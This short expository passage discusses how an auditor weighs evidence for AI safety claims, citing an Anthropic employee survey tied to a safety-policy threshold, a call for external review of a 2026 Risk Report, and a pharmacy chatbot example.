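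Anthropic's survey concerned a high-stakes question in which the company had a strong interest. Anthropic told employees on the form that their answers were one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a threshold in the company's safety policy. An auditor should want each original answer, the follow-up messages and evidence from outside the company before relying on such a survey.

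Someone also has to decide whether the stakes are high enough for an external review. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, had the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report but had not done so. thezvi wants the Trust to request one next time.

A summary is almost no evidence for the claim that the pharmacy chatbot never recommends a dose for a child, so the auditor needs the conversations themselves. A wrong answer could kill someone, and a company that knew of such failures would have the strongest reason to write a reassuring letter.
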